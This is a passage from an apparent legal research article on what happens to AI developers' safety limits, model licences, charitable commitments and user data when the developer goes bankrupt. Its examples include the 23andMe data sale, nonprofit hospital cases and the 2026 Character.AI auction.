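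The split matters most to companies that build on someone else's model. Chafetz and colleagues distinguish a company that has fine-tuned a licensed model from one that only has access to a model on the vendor's servers. The first may own its adjustments but still needs the licence to use them. The second has little to sell apart from its access contract. Under the hypothetical test, if the contract counted as a nonassignable licence, the model's owner could prevent either company from assuming it. The company's remaining option might be to leave the licence out of its plan, neither assuming nor rejecting it, and hope that it "rides through" the bankruptcy. Mondaq presents this option as a response to criticism of the hypothetical test. Ride-through would not help a buyer of the assets, who needs the licence to be assigned.

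Under the actual test, a buyer that needs a nontransferable licence has a reason to buy the company's stock through a plan instead of buying its assets. The buyer would then acquire the corporation with its charter, so the charter's purpose limits would apply until the plan or the new owner changed them.

A buyer may not inherit all the licences an AI company relies on. In April 2026, a group of technology companies launched the Shared AI License Foundation to help members obtain nonexclusive licences to basic AI patents. A buyer outside the group might have to join it or negotiate with the patent owners. Licences for open-weight models often restrict how licensees use the model or how many users they may serve, and Baker Donelson warns that a sale can trigger termination or renegotiation of these licences. The developer of an open-weight model could include safety terms in its licence, and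 a buyer who needed the model would have to accept them.

### Partners that keep the company's technology

The bankrupt company may also have licensed its own models to others. If the estate rejects such a licence, section 365(n) lets a licensee of intellectual property keep its existing rights for the rest of the term. The licensee must keep paying royalties and can no longer deduct its losses from them. It can enforce an exclusivity clause, but it cannot demand updates or technical support. If the contract entitles the licensee to a copy of the technology, the estate must hand one over on written request.

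The Code's definition of intellectual property includes trade secrets, so Baker Donelson concludes that section 365(n) probably covers a licence to secret model weights. Section 365(n) does not cover trademarks, but the Supreme Court gave trademark licensees largely similar protection in *Mission Product Holdings, Inc. v. Tempnology, LLC* (Kagan, 2019). Tempnology had licensed its Coolcore brand to Mission. After filing for bankruptcy, Tempnology rejected the contract and argued that Mission had lost the right to use the brand. The Court held that rejection "breaches a contract but does not rescind it", so Mission kept the rights that would survive a breach outside bankruptcy.

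Mann's *Opinion analysis* recounts the example Kagan used to explain this. A dealer leases a photocopier to a law firm and promises to service it. If the dealer stops the service, the firm can sue or end the lease, but the dealer cannot take back the machine. A partner with its own copy of the model weights is in much the same position as the law firm. A customer that uses the model only through the company's servers has no copy to keep, so if the estate stops the service, the customer is left with a claim for damages.

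A large partner's licence could outlast a bankruptcy sale. Under terms announced in October 2025, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. If OpenAI went bankrupt before then with those terms in place, Microsoft could probably keep the rights it had on the day of filing, but not get rights to models the buyer developed later. Microsoft would be bound by the licence's restrictions but not by OpenAI's charter. The buyer would probably take over the right to enforce those restrictions, but might have no interest in doing so.

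The buyer would prefer to acquire the technology without such a licence. According to Reorg, *Mission Product* makes it harder for a seller to use the threat of rejection to renegotiate a licence or to resell the rights free and clear. Baker Donelson writes that section 365(n) rights generally survive a section 363 sale. A partner should still object to any sale order that might remove its licence, because a buyer could cite the Seventh Circuit ruling that wiped out a tenant's lease. That ruling is relevant because another part of section 365 protects tenants much as section 365(n) protects licensees.

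### Whether suppliers would ask for safety terms

At least one supplier has publicly linked access to its computing power to safety. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to lease its Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that the company "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity (Fortune, 2026). The press release did not mention such a clause. Musk had spent time with Anthropic's senior staff before the deal and was impressed by their efforts to make Claude good for humanity, according to posts that Willison quotes.

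If the contract contains this clause, a buyer that took over the lease would have to accept it. Bankruptcy law would probably not override the clause, because it depends on what the AI does and not on the customer's insolvency. But the lease might be worth little to the buyer. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* describes a 180-day term followed by a right to cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceX also develops Grok, a competing model, and could want the chips back. A short contract gives a supplier more power over a buyer than a vague safety clause does, because the supplier can refuse to continue.

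Other suppliers and partners have varying degrees of power over a sale, and most have limited reasons to use it for safety:

| Supplier or partner | Could it block a transfer to the buyer? | Likely interest in safety terms |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud or chip supplier with a long contract | Usually not, if the buyer cures defaults and can perform | Limited; it mainly wants payment |
| Cloud or chip supplier with a short contract | It can cancel or decline to renew | Depends on the supplier |
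| Patent licensor | Yes, for a nonexclusive licence | Low; it may want money or to exclude a rival |
| Data licensor | Often | Low; it cares mainly about its own works |
| Owner of a licensed base model | Usually | Moderate; misuse could damage its reputation |
| Partner licensed to use the company's model | No, but it may keep its own licence | Low; it can continue whatever the buyer does |

A large cloud provider would risk a lot by making safety a condition of transferring its contract. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google alone is $121.3 billion, by Sean's account. If Google's demands drove away a buyer willing to take over the contract, Google could be left with an unsecured claim and large unused capacity. It might still worry about legal liability or bad publicity from hosting a dangerous model. But because Google sells its own Gemini models, a judge could suspect that its safety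 concerns were an attempt to weaken a competitor.

A licensor with a veto under section 365(c)(1) does not have to justify refusing, so it could make the buyer promise to keep certain safety limits. Unlike the old charter, that promise would be a contract that the licensor could enforce against the buyer in court. But the disputes that have reached the courts suggest more commercial motives. Pasteur's licensing director testified that it would not have given its competitor a licence on Cambridge Biotech's terms. ABI describes the *Catapult* ruling as giving licensors "extraordinary power" over companies in bankruptcy, and a licensor could use that power simply to charge more.

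The owner of a base model would have the best chance of imposing safety terms, because a buyer could not run the product without a licence from that owner. But Anthropic and OpenAI train their own models, so a buyer of their weights would need no such licence. If a cloud provider asked for too much, the buyer could move the weights to another supplier's chips.

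## Promises that bankruptcy law protects: privacy policies and charitable missions

In 2005 Congress amended the Bankruptcy Code to protect two kinds of promise that a company made before it failed. One set of amendments restricts sales of customers' personal data, and another restricts sales of property by charities. Both protect people who may never have lent the company money, as a purpose limit at an AI company is supposed to do. Cases under these amendments give some idea of how courts might treat such a limit, and of how much its protection would depend on a statute.

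### Toysmart and the privacy ombudsman

Toysmart.com, an online toy retailer in which Disney held a majority stake, closed in May 2000 and offered its customer list for sale. The list included children's names and birth dates, and the company's privacy policy had promised never to share such information with third parties. The Federal Trade Commission sued, arguing that a sale would make the promise deceptive. It then agreed to a settlement that would have let Toysmart sell the list only with the rest of the business, and only to a buyer that was in a related market and would keep the old policy. Dozens of state attorneys general objected that even this would break the promise. The bankruptcy judge declined to approve conditions on a sale before a buyer had been found, and in 2001 a Disney subsidiary paid $50,000 so that Toysmart would destroy the list.

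Congress responded with section 363(b)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code. It applies if a company told consumers that it would not transfer their personal information to outsiders, and that policy was in effect when the company filed for bankruptcy. The estate can then sell the information only if the sale is consistent with the policy or the judge approves it after the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman. To approve a sale this way, the judge must consider its circumstances and find that nobody has shown it would violate other laws.

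Under section 332, the U.S. Trustee appoints the ombudsman, an independent expert who can advise the judge on the policy, the likely effects on customers' privacy and possible alternatives. The ombudsman has no veto. An ombudsman also took part in the Character.AI case in 2026.

These rules would cover only part of what an AI company sells. They protect identifying details that people gave to get a product for personal or household use, so they would probably cover the account records of a consumer chatbot's users but not those of business customers. They don't cover model weights as such. They also matter less than they did in 2000, because most privacy policies now warn that the company may transfer data if it sells the business.

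### The dispute over 23andMe's data

The best-known test of the privacy rules is the sale of 23andMe, a genetic-testing company that filed for Chapter 11 in St. Louis in March 2025. It had about 13 million customers and faced claims over a 2023 breach that exposed the data of roughly 7 million people. Judge Brian Walsh's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) for the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri describes a three-day auction with seven bidders and an opening bid of $52 million. The drug maker Regeneron won with a bid of $256 million. TTAM Research Institute, a new nonprofit that 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki had set up and funded, then offered $305 million, and Regeneron did not raise its bid in a final round.

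More than 30 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale, mostly over privacy. Many settled or stopped opposing it, but California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah did not. Their laws require a genetic-testing company to get a customer's separate, express consent before transferring that customer's genetic data to most outsiders. 23andMe planned to move the data into a new subsidiary and then sell the subsidiary to TTAM, without asking customers for consent.

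The ombudsman, law professor Neil Richards, could not determine whether the sale was consistent with 23andMe's promises or state law. He treated all the company's public assurances about privacy, including statements on its website that customers controlled their data, as part of its policy. According to The Record's *23andMe privacy ombudsman recommends company obtains consent for sale of customer data*, messages from worried customers influenced his advice. He recommended that 23andMe get each customer's consent before the transfer. Failing that, TTAM could take the data but not use it until the customer agreed.

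Loeb & Loeb's *23andMe Bankruptcy* (2025), a law firm's commentary, criticizes this reasoning. 23andMe had promised, for example, not to share genetic data with employers or insurers without consent. The firm points out that a company can keep that promise and still sell the whole business to a buyer that takes over its obligations.

### How the judge read the policy and the state laws

Walsh read the word "policy" in section 363(b)(1) more narrowly than the ombudsman had. He held that it means the formal privacy policy in effect on the day of filing, and that older versions and marketing statements do not count. Every version of 23andMe's main policy since 2007 had warned that the company might sell personal data along with its assets, so the sale was consistent with the policy. This reading lets a company loosen its policy just before it files, and Walsh agreed with a law review article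 that called the section an "invitation for mischief". He expected the harm to be limited because the company would still have to comply with other laws.

23andMe and TTAM had argued that a sale consistent with the company's own policy did not have to comply with state privacy law. Walsh rejected this argument, which he thought no court had considered. He reasoned that a for-profit company in bankruptcy must generally obey laws that restrict the transfer of its property, because otherwise a trustee could ignore the laws on selling firearms or human organs.

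He then found that the sale did not violate the five states' laws. Moving the data to a wholly owned subsidiary was technically a transfer, but he thought the legislatures could not have meant to require every customer's consent whenever a company rearranged its own subsidiaries. Selling the subsidiary did not need consent either, because the state laws do not regulate who owns a genetic-testing company.

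*The 23andMe Court Got It Right; Is that Wrong?* (2025), a post on the bankruptcy law blog Credit Slips, agrees with the result but finds a weakness in the argument about the subsidiary. According to the post, Walsh showed that the word "transfer" must have some limits, but not that this transaction fell outside them. The post adds that an appeals judge who reads statutes more literally might have disagreed.

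An AI company could try the same structure. If a law or contract prohibited it from transferring its model weights to an outsider, it might put the weights in a new subsidiary with an ordinary charter and then sell the subsidiary. A judge could refuse to allow this if the buyer planned to use the model very differently, since Walsh's exception covered transfers that kept the business going "with no adverse effect on customers". But a restriction that applies only to transfers, and not to changes of ownership, is fairly easy to avoid.

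### The terms the buyer accepted

The same court's *Order (I) Approving (A) the Debtors' Entry into the Sale Transaction Documents* (2025) gave TTAM the assets free and clear of a long list of claims, covenants and "restrictions". But it also provided that the list did not limit TTAM's privacy obligations. TTAM must follow 23andMe's privacy policies, always let customers delete their data, and notify them before using the data for a new purpose. It must have its data security audited every year and give state regulators a summary on request. The order also made binding a set of voluntary safeguards that bar TTAM from sharing personal information with insurers and limit its freedom to sell the business later.

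The order shows that a judge can hold a buyer to rules about its future conduct, even in a free-and-clear sale. A judge could write an AI company's sale order the same way, with specific safety rules in place of the privacy terms. But TTAM had already agreed to the privacy terms, and the order states that its findings on customer data have "no precedential value".

Walsh declined to impose stricter terms than TTAM had accepted. A consent requirement might have ended the deal, or led the parties to use a Chapter 11 plan under which TTAM would own 23andMe itself. Under that plan, the data would have stayed with the same company, so the state consent laws would not have applied. It would have cost the estate perhaps $20 million, and customers would have lost TTAM's extra privacy commitments. Walsh saw no reason to prefer that outcome.

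The ombudsman had also proposed forbidding TTAM to use the data against customers' best interests. Walsh thought this creative but impractical, because he could not set up a system to decide what the duty required, who could enforce it and which court would hear disputes. A duty to develop AI for the benefit of humanity would raise the same questions. Customers' right to delete their data is much easier to enforce, and nearly 2 million of them deleted their accounts during the case.

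The opinion leaves some room for a judge to intervene. In a footnote, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri said that a company's refusal to consider privacy could at some point show "a lack of sound business judgment". Walsh was also confident that a bankruptcy court could prevent a miscarriage of justice, but he did not explore the limits of that power. An opponent of a reckless sale of model weights could cite the court's footnote, though it is weak support for blocking a deal worth billions of dollars.

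Walsh did not have to choose between privacy and price, because TTAM was the highest bidder, by $49 million. The Missouri Attorney General nevertheless announced that the states had kept 23andMe from auctioning genetic data "to the highest bidder". Many of the main creditors were also customers whose data the breach had exposed, so they stood to gain from both a high price and strong privacy terms. Creditors of an AI company would have less reason to care about its safety limits.

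### California's appeals

California tried to stop the sale from closing. On July 7, 2025, Judge Walsh refused to pause it and found that the state's appeal would probably fail on standing alone, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Judge Denies California Bid to Pause State Data Transfer* (2025). A bankruptcy rule lets state attorneys general speak for consumer creditors but does not let them appeal. An attorney general who opposed the sale of an AI company could face the same obstacle.

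A district judge allowed a brief pause but then ruled that the sale could proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Sale to Proceed as California Continues Appeal (Correct)* (2025). Paul, Weiss' *23andMe Wins Eighth Circuit Decision Allowing Sale to Move Forward*, written by 23andMe's lawyers, reports that the Eighth Circuit also refused to intervene and that the sale closed. California dropped its Eighth Circuit appeal in August, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Drops Appeal of 23andMe's Genetic Data Asset Sale* (2025). No appeals court appears to have reviewed Walsh's reading of the privacy rules.

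California later sued the old company, now called Chrome Holding, over the 2023 breach. Insurance Journal's *California Cannot Seek Damages From 23andMe Successor Over 2023 Data Breach* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Walsh barred the claims for money under the company's Chapter 11 plan but let the state seek other remedies. An order against Chrome Holding would have little effect on how anyone uses the genetic data, because TTAM's subsidiary now owns it.

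### The rules for charities

The Code protects charities more directly, by requiring them to follow state law when they transfer property. Walker and Frumkin explain the rules in a paper published alongside Cyganowski, Green and Feeney (2015), in *Selected Issues in Health Care Bankruptcy Cases*. If a corporation is not a business or commercial one, section 363(d)(1) allows the estate to sell its property only in accordance with the nonbankruptcy law on transfers by nonprofits. Section 1129(a)(16) sets the same requirement for transfers under a Chapter 11 plan.

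Under section 541(f), a tax-exempt charity in bankruptcy can transfer property to a buyer that is not a tax-exempt charity, such as a for-profit company, only under the conditions that would have applied outside bankruptcy. For example, if state law requires the attorney general's approval, the charity still needs it after filing for bankruptcy. Walker and Frumkin warn that a regulator's opposition can prevent a charity from reorganizing. Creditors cannot force a nonprofit into bankruptcy, or move its case from Chapter 11 to Chapter 7 without its consent.

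The strength of this protection depends on the state. The Code has no rule for how judges should weigh a charity's mission against its debts, so they have to look to state law.

### Two bids for a retirement community

Courts considered charitable missions even before Congress passed these rules. In *In re United Healthcare System* (D.N.J. 1997), a nonprofit hospital company in Newark, New Jersey, chose to sell to Saint Barnabas, another nonprofit, rather than to a competing bidder. The bankruptcy judge refused to approve the sale, but the district court reversed. It held that a charity's directors have a duty to its mission and may consider factors other than price, such as the community's need for health care.

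The fullest example under the 2005 rules is *In re HHH Choices Health Plan*, which the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York decided in 2016. Hebrew Hospital Senior Housing, an insolvent nonprofit, ran a retirement community whose residents had paid large entrance fees. Many were entitled to refunds, so they were the charity's creditors as well as its beneficiaries.

Bethel, a Methodist nonprofit, offered to keep the community running with on-site care. It would refund up to 100% of the fees, but the timing and amount depended on apartment sales and other financial benchmarks. The rival bidder, Focus, proposed a different operating model. It offered holders of one type of contract 65% of their refunds immediately and everyone else 100%. The charity's board chose Bethel, but the creditors' committee favored Focus.

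The test under New York law is whether the price is fair and reasonable and whether the sale furthers the charity's purposes or its members' interests. The judge held that neither the mission nor the creditors' recovery automatically takes priority, so the court had to balance them. He gave the board's choice only limited deference because the board had not fully calculated how each bid would affect creditors or examined the two bids with equal care. He also held that the bankruptcy court could apply the state's rules itself, so the sale did not need a state court's approval.

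Bethel won after its lender's testimony and stress tests of its finances convinced the judge that it could run the community and pay refunds. He could not calculate which bid was worth more to the residents, because one offered less money sooner and the other offered possibly more money later. Losing on-site care would also have harmed the residents in ways that could not be measured in money.

An AI company's board could learn from this case to estimate the cost of a safety condition before asking a judge to accept it. But the ruling doesn't show that a court would make creditors give up a clearly better offer for the sake of a mission. In the earlier example, with bids of $7 billion and $6 billion, the creditors' loss would be easy to calculate, and few of them would get any special benefit from the safer buyer.

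### Verity and the attorney general's conditions

*In re Verity Health System* shows that the charity rules can fail to preserve even specific, written conditions. Verity ran nonprofit hospitals in California. In 2015 the state's attorney general, Kamala Harris, approved a restructuring of the system on several conditions. *California AG tries to halt sale of 2 hospitals*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the conditions required O'Connor Hospital and St. Louise Regional Hospital to provide acute and emergency care for 10 years.

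Verity filed for bankruptcy in August 2018. Santa Clara County bid $235 million for the two hospitals, according to the National Law Review. In December, Judge Ernest Robles of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California authorized a sale free and clear of the 2015 conditions. Congress had required the court to follow state law, but Robles reasoned that state law gave the attorney general no authority over a nonprofit hospital's sale to a county government, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Bloomberg Law's *Verity Health Hospital Sale OK'd Despite California's Appeal* (2019) reports that the sale went ahead while the next attorney general, Xavier Becerra, appealed.

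The county was a public buyer with its own reasons to keep the hospitals open. Verity's later sales involved private companies, which gave the attorney general a stronger claim to oversight. When Verity proposed selling four other hospitals to SGM, Becerra required one to stay open for at least 10 years, another for five and the Seton center for six, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Conditions on sale of 4 California hospitals endanger deal*. SGM had agreed in its contract to accept a list of conditions. If the attorney general demanded materially different ones, Verity could ask the court to remove the extra conditions under section 363(f), as the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California (2020) explained. The sale never closed.

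Verity then arranged to sell one of the four, St. Francis Medical Center, to Prime Healthcare for more than $350 million. Becerra set 21 conditions, and Verity challenged three as too burdensome. ABI reports that Robles overruled Becerra's objections and allowed a sale free of the disputed obligations. The parties later settled. In an order approving the settlement, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California withdrew its ruling, and the sale proceeded without the extra conditions. The order treated those conditions as an "interest in property" only for that transaction, so it provides little support for a general rule that a judge can remove an attorney general's conditions.

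Robles had seen a condition drive away a buyer in an earlier case. The American Bankruptcy Institute describes a hospital whose buyer withdrew because the attorney general wanted it to provide $2.24 million of charity care a year. The hospital closed, discharged all its patients and sold most of its assets for effectively $8 million less. Defenders of an AI company's safety limits face a somewhat different danger. The model would still exist after a failed sale, and the estate might later sell the weights to a worse buyer, with fewer staff left to run the model safely.

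### Whether the charity rules reach OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, a charitable nonprofit, controls OpenAI's business, which is a public benefit corporation (PBC). The foundation also holds ordinary stock in the PBC, and Not For Private Gain (2026) values that stake at close to $200 billion.

The charity rules would almost certainly not apply to a sale by the PBC, because they depend on what kind of corporation the debtor is. Walker and Frumkin explain that courts look at a company's charter, its activities and its status under state law. In one case, a creditor argued that a nonprofit nursing home was a business because it was closely tied to a for-profit company with the same owner. The court still treated the nursing home as a nonprofit. By the same logic, a for-profit company does not become a charity just because a nonprofit controls it. OpenAI's PBC also has investors who expect a financial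 return.

If the foundation went bankrupt, the charity rules would govern a sale of its stock in the PBC. But if only the PBC went bankrupt, its models would belong to the PBC's estate, and the foundation would be a stockholder whose stake could become worthless.

An attorney general might argue that some of OpenAI's assets still belong to charity because OpenAI developed them as a nonprofit. Under the Bankruptcy Code, creditors largely cannot reach property that a debtor holds in trust for someone else. This argument would be difficult to win because the state would have to trace a trust into particular assets, and current models are several generations removed from OpenAI's early work. The company could also reply that both attorneys general agreed not to oppose the 2025 restructuring.

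In exchange for that agreement, they obtained 20 concessions, by Not For Private Gain's count. Besides following the mission-only rule for safety decisions, OpenAI must publish an annual report on its progress toward the mission and give the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs. The foundation must also have at least two directors who do not serve on the PBC's board. The coalition reported in September 2026, about a month before the deadline, that only one such director was in place.

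The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt releases and require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. These powers therefore have some practical use while OpenAI owns its models.

A buyer of OpenAI's assets would not automatically inherit these commitments:

- The mission-only rule is in the PBC's certificate, which would stay with the PBC.
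- The committee's approval rights come from a contract, according to Not For Private Gain. The buyer would not be a party to it unless it took the contract over, and the estate could probably reject it. The foundation would then have a claim for damages that would be very hard to calculate.
- The promises to the attorneys general bind OpenAI. Even if they purport to cover successors, a sale order would normally declare that the buyer is not one.

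The Verity case is a discouraging precedent for the attorneys general. As with OpenAI, a state had attached conditions to a restructuring, and a bankruptcy judge removed them three years later. In Verity, California had a law regulating sales of nonprofit hospitals, and federal law required the court to follow it. The state would have neither advantage against a buyer of OpenAI's assets. It could still enforce general laws against the buyer, such as California's rules on the safety of advanced AI, but those laws would apply regardless of what OpenAI had promised.

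The attorneys general would have their best chance before the sale, as the states did with 23andMe. They could ask to be heard, threaten a long dispute and offer to drop their objections if the buyer accepted specific safety terms. A company losing money every day would have a strong reason to settle. The result would still depend on finding a buyer willing to agree.

### No equivalent rule for public benefit corporations

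Congress did not deliberately leave PBCs out of the 2005 amendments, because no state had a benefit corporation law until Maryland passed one in 2010. Delaware followed in 2013. A judge could therefore reasonably ask whether the reasons for respecting a charity's mission also apply to a PBC. But most judges would hesitate to extend a rule about nonprofits to a company that Delaware law defines as for-profit.

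*United Healthcare* is the best case for doing so, because the court respected the directors' duty to a mission before the Code required it to follow state charity law. Its reasoning could support a PBC's board that chose a somewhat lower bid from a safer buyer. A charity's directors, however, do not have to balance its mission against stockholders' profit. The decision also let directors consider the mission when choosing a buyer but did not impose it on every later owner.

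The 23andMe ruling weakens Hampson's argument that 28 U.S.C. § 959(b) keeps a PBC's duties alive in bankruptcy. The states cited the same provision against the 23andMe sale, but Walsh answered that it governs how a company manages and operates its property, not a sale outside the ordinary course of business. He had already found that the sale complied with state law, so this was only an additional reason for his decision. The ruling does not bind other courts, but creditors of a PBC would certainly cite it.

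Another part of the ruling could help a company whose charter restricts transfers of its models. Walsh relied on *In re Schauer* (1987), in which the Eighth Circuit did not let a trustee sell certificates in a farm cooperative without the board consent that the cooperative's bylaws required. An AI company's safety trust could argue that courts should likewise enforce a charter rule requiring the trust's approval before a transfer of model weights. But the farmers held an interest in someone else's organization, on its terms, whereas the AI company would own its weights outright. Delaware's section 303 would also let the company carry out the court's order without the usual corporate approvals.

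A law restricting the transfer itself would be harder to avoid. On Walsh's reasoning, if a state let developers transfer powerful models only to companies with certain safety measures, a bankrupt developer would generally have to comply, unless the law conflicted with the Bankruptcy Code. The law would also have to cover the sale of a subsidiary that owned the weights, or a seller could use the structure that worked for 23andMe.

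## The Character.AI bankruptcy sale of 2026

Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Seven weeks later it auctioned the app, its AI models and the accounts of millions of users. The winning bidder was a company formed less than three weeks before the auction. As of December 5, the sale was still pending, with a court hearing scheduled for December 7 and 8.

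The published accounts of the case don't suggest that the company's charter contained a purpose limit. They don't describe the company as a public benefit corporation, and the objections they report concern privacy, child safety and the auction rules. Only the charter could settle the question. If it states no public benefit, the case tests what happens to a company's public promises in a sale and how much regulators can get from a buyer, but not a purpose limit.

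### Google's deal and the company's decline

Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Its users create characters with distinct personalities and chat with them. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026).

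In August 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's technology. Siegler (2026), in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*, calls this a "hackquisition", a deal that gets a buyer most of what it wants from a startup without buying it. The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to Google to work on its AI models, according to Contrary Research.

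The app, its users and its legal problems stayed with Character.AI. Any purpose limit in the company's charter would have stayed there too, so even a solvent company can free its technology from its charter's restrictions by licensing it.

The company's legal problems grew after the founders left. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued it after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that the parties settled and the court dismissed the case in October 2026. Other families and several states also sued. In October 2025 the company began restricting open-ended chats for users under 18, and it later ended them.

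### The finances behind the petition

*Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) describes in detail the best source on the company's finances, a sworn declaration by its chief executive, Colin Adams. The app had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of two hours a day on it. In August 2026 it brought in $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising, but the company was losing $8–9 million a month. Computing power accounted for 45% of its costs. If that share held in August, computing cost about $6 million that month, more than the company's revenue.

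Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that, in a court application, the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". According to Koebler, the company also conceded that the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

Character.AI had $59.4 million in cash when it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, enough to cover about seven months of losses, according to Rijo's *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt.

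By then, the company had lost most of its staff. In September 2026, Disney hired Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, as its first chief technology officer. In all, 66 of the company's 86 employees left for Disney, and 18 remained to run the app. Adams, who took over from Anand, came from the company's financial adviser and had held the job for less than a month.

Before the filing, the company's investment bank approached 28 potential buyers and received only one offer, which was unusable. The banker said the lawsuits and regulatory problems had deterred bidders, according to Rijo's *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (2026). The company announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind down the platform unless the bankruptcy produced a bid to keep it running.

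### Disney's licence and the bidding rules

Disney was the stalking horse bidder for part of the property, offering $20 million for a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims the company owned. A year earlier, Disney had sent Character.AI a letter demanding that it stop using Disney's characters without permission.

The licence was non-exclusive, so the company could still sell the underlying technology to someone else. In a similar sale of a frontier developer's models, safety limits that the buyer accepted would not bind a company that already held such a licence.

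Before the petition, Disney had already paid the company $7.5 million and signed a services agreement with it on September 18. The proposed order for Disney would approve the licence and the services agreement as one "integrated transaction", according to the company's court-approved *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). After the states objected, the company rewrote its sale notice to list ten terms of that order, including a release going back to "the beginning of time", according to Rijo's *Character.ai rewrites Disney sale notice after 39 states and DC object* (2026).

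State attorneys general also objected to the auction rules, which would require a rival to Disney to bid at least $21.7 million, or Disney's price plus its $700,000 break-up fee and another $1 million. The states calculated that the rules would exclude bids between $15.2 million and $21.7 million, even though these would bring the estate more money than Disney's deal, according to Rijo's *32 states say Character.ai sale rules block bids that would beat Disney* (2026). They also complained that Disney would keep the former chief executive and the other staff even if it lost the auction, according to Rijo's *Disney keeps Character.ai's ex-CEO and staff even if outbid, 8 states say* (2026). By October 28, 39 states and the District of Columbia had joined the objection.

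Judge Brendan Shannon indicated at a hearing on October 30 that he would overrule the states' objections, and he entered the bidding order on November 4. Disney kept its fee and the $21.7 million floor. Rijo's *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (2026) reports that the revised rules set the auction for December 1 and no longer treated silence as consent. Treating silence as consent could have affected anyone with a right in the assets, because consent is one of the five grounds for a free-and-clear sale.

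Disney won the licence at its opening price of $20 million. The outcome doesn't show whether the states were right about the floor, since a bidder willing to pay $18 million would have had no reason to take part.

### Three prices for the platform

The rest of the business, including the app, the brand and the models, had no opening bidder until November 14, when the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed in Delaware the day before, as the stalking horse. The company tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but Shannon approved the bidder on condition that the company identify who was behind it, according to Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

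Press reports give three different prices for the platform, which measure different things:

| Price | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Cash in the opening bid of November 14; the bidder also offered to take over some liabilities |
| $24.7 million | Cash in the winning bid |
| "Over $32 million" | Cash and non-cash value in the winning bid |

The company gave the highest figure in its December 2 announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash figure appears in The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) connects the two, reporting $24.7 million in cash plus other consideration. These accounts do not itemize the non-cash portion, which is at least $7.3 million. Much of it is probably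 liabilities that the buyer agreed to take over, since the opening bid included some. None of the three figures includes Disney's $20 million.

The bidding more than doubled the cash price even though 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. The company also named a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings. The sale probably went better than the failed effort before the filing partly because a bankruptcy buyer can get a court order protecting it from old claims. The contract with Smirks and Pangs depends heavily on that protection.

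### What the purchase agreement gives the buyer

Smirks and Pangs signed a 60-page purchase agreement on November 16, while its bid was still $10 million in cash. According to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026), the agreement contains promises about users' consent, age checks, minors and the company's dealings with state attorneys general. The contract template that the company had published 11 days earlier contained none of these promises.

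The promises expire when the sale closes. Character.AI made them to the buyer, not to users, so users have less reason to worry about this. Until then, the buyer can refuse to close if it learns that, for example, the company misdescribed its age checks. After closing, the buyer could not use the promises to claim money back from the estate. This arrangement is common when a bankrupt seller is about to distribute its cash to creditors.

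The buyer made no promises in the agreement about privacy or safety after closing, which is the bigger gap for users. The agreement also requires a sale order with several protections for the buyer.

The order must let users' chats and account data move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". If Shannon agrees, the buyer will not have to ask each user for permission, a step the ombudsman in the 23andMe case had recommended.

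It must also find that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" with Character.AI before closing. A family whose child was harmed before then could still make a claim against the estate, but not against the company that now runs the same chatbots. Without that finding, the family could try to argue successor liability. The finding would not protect the buyer if one of the models harmed someone after closing.

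Finally, the order must not impose obligations the buyer has not accepted. Two private parties cannot take away a judge's power to set conditions, but the clause could give the buyer grounds to abandon the purchase if Shannon adds a condition it dislikes. He would then have to weigh any new safeguard against the risk of losing the bid. A buyer of a frontier developer's weights could ask for the same clause, and a judge who wanted to preserve the old safety limits would face a similar choice with far more money at stake.

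The states have less power than the judge to drive the buyer away. Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) explains that the template's definition of a "material adverse effect" on the business excludes investigations and objections by attorneys general. If the signed agreement kept this exclusion, the buyer could not back out by claiming that the states' opposition was a material adverse effect.

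The company and the buyer could still amend the agreement. The price after the auction differs from that of November 16, and other terms may differ too.

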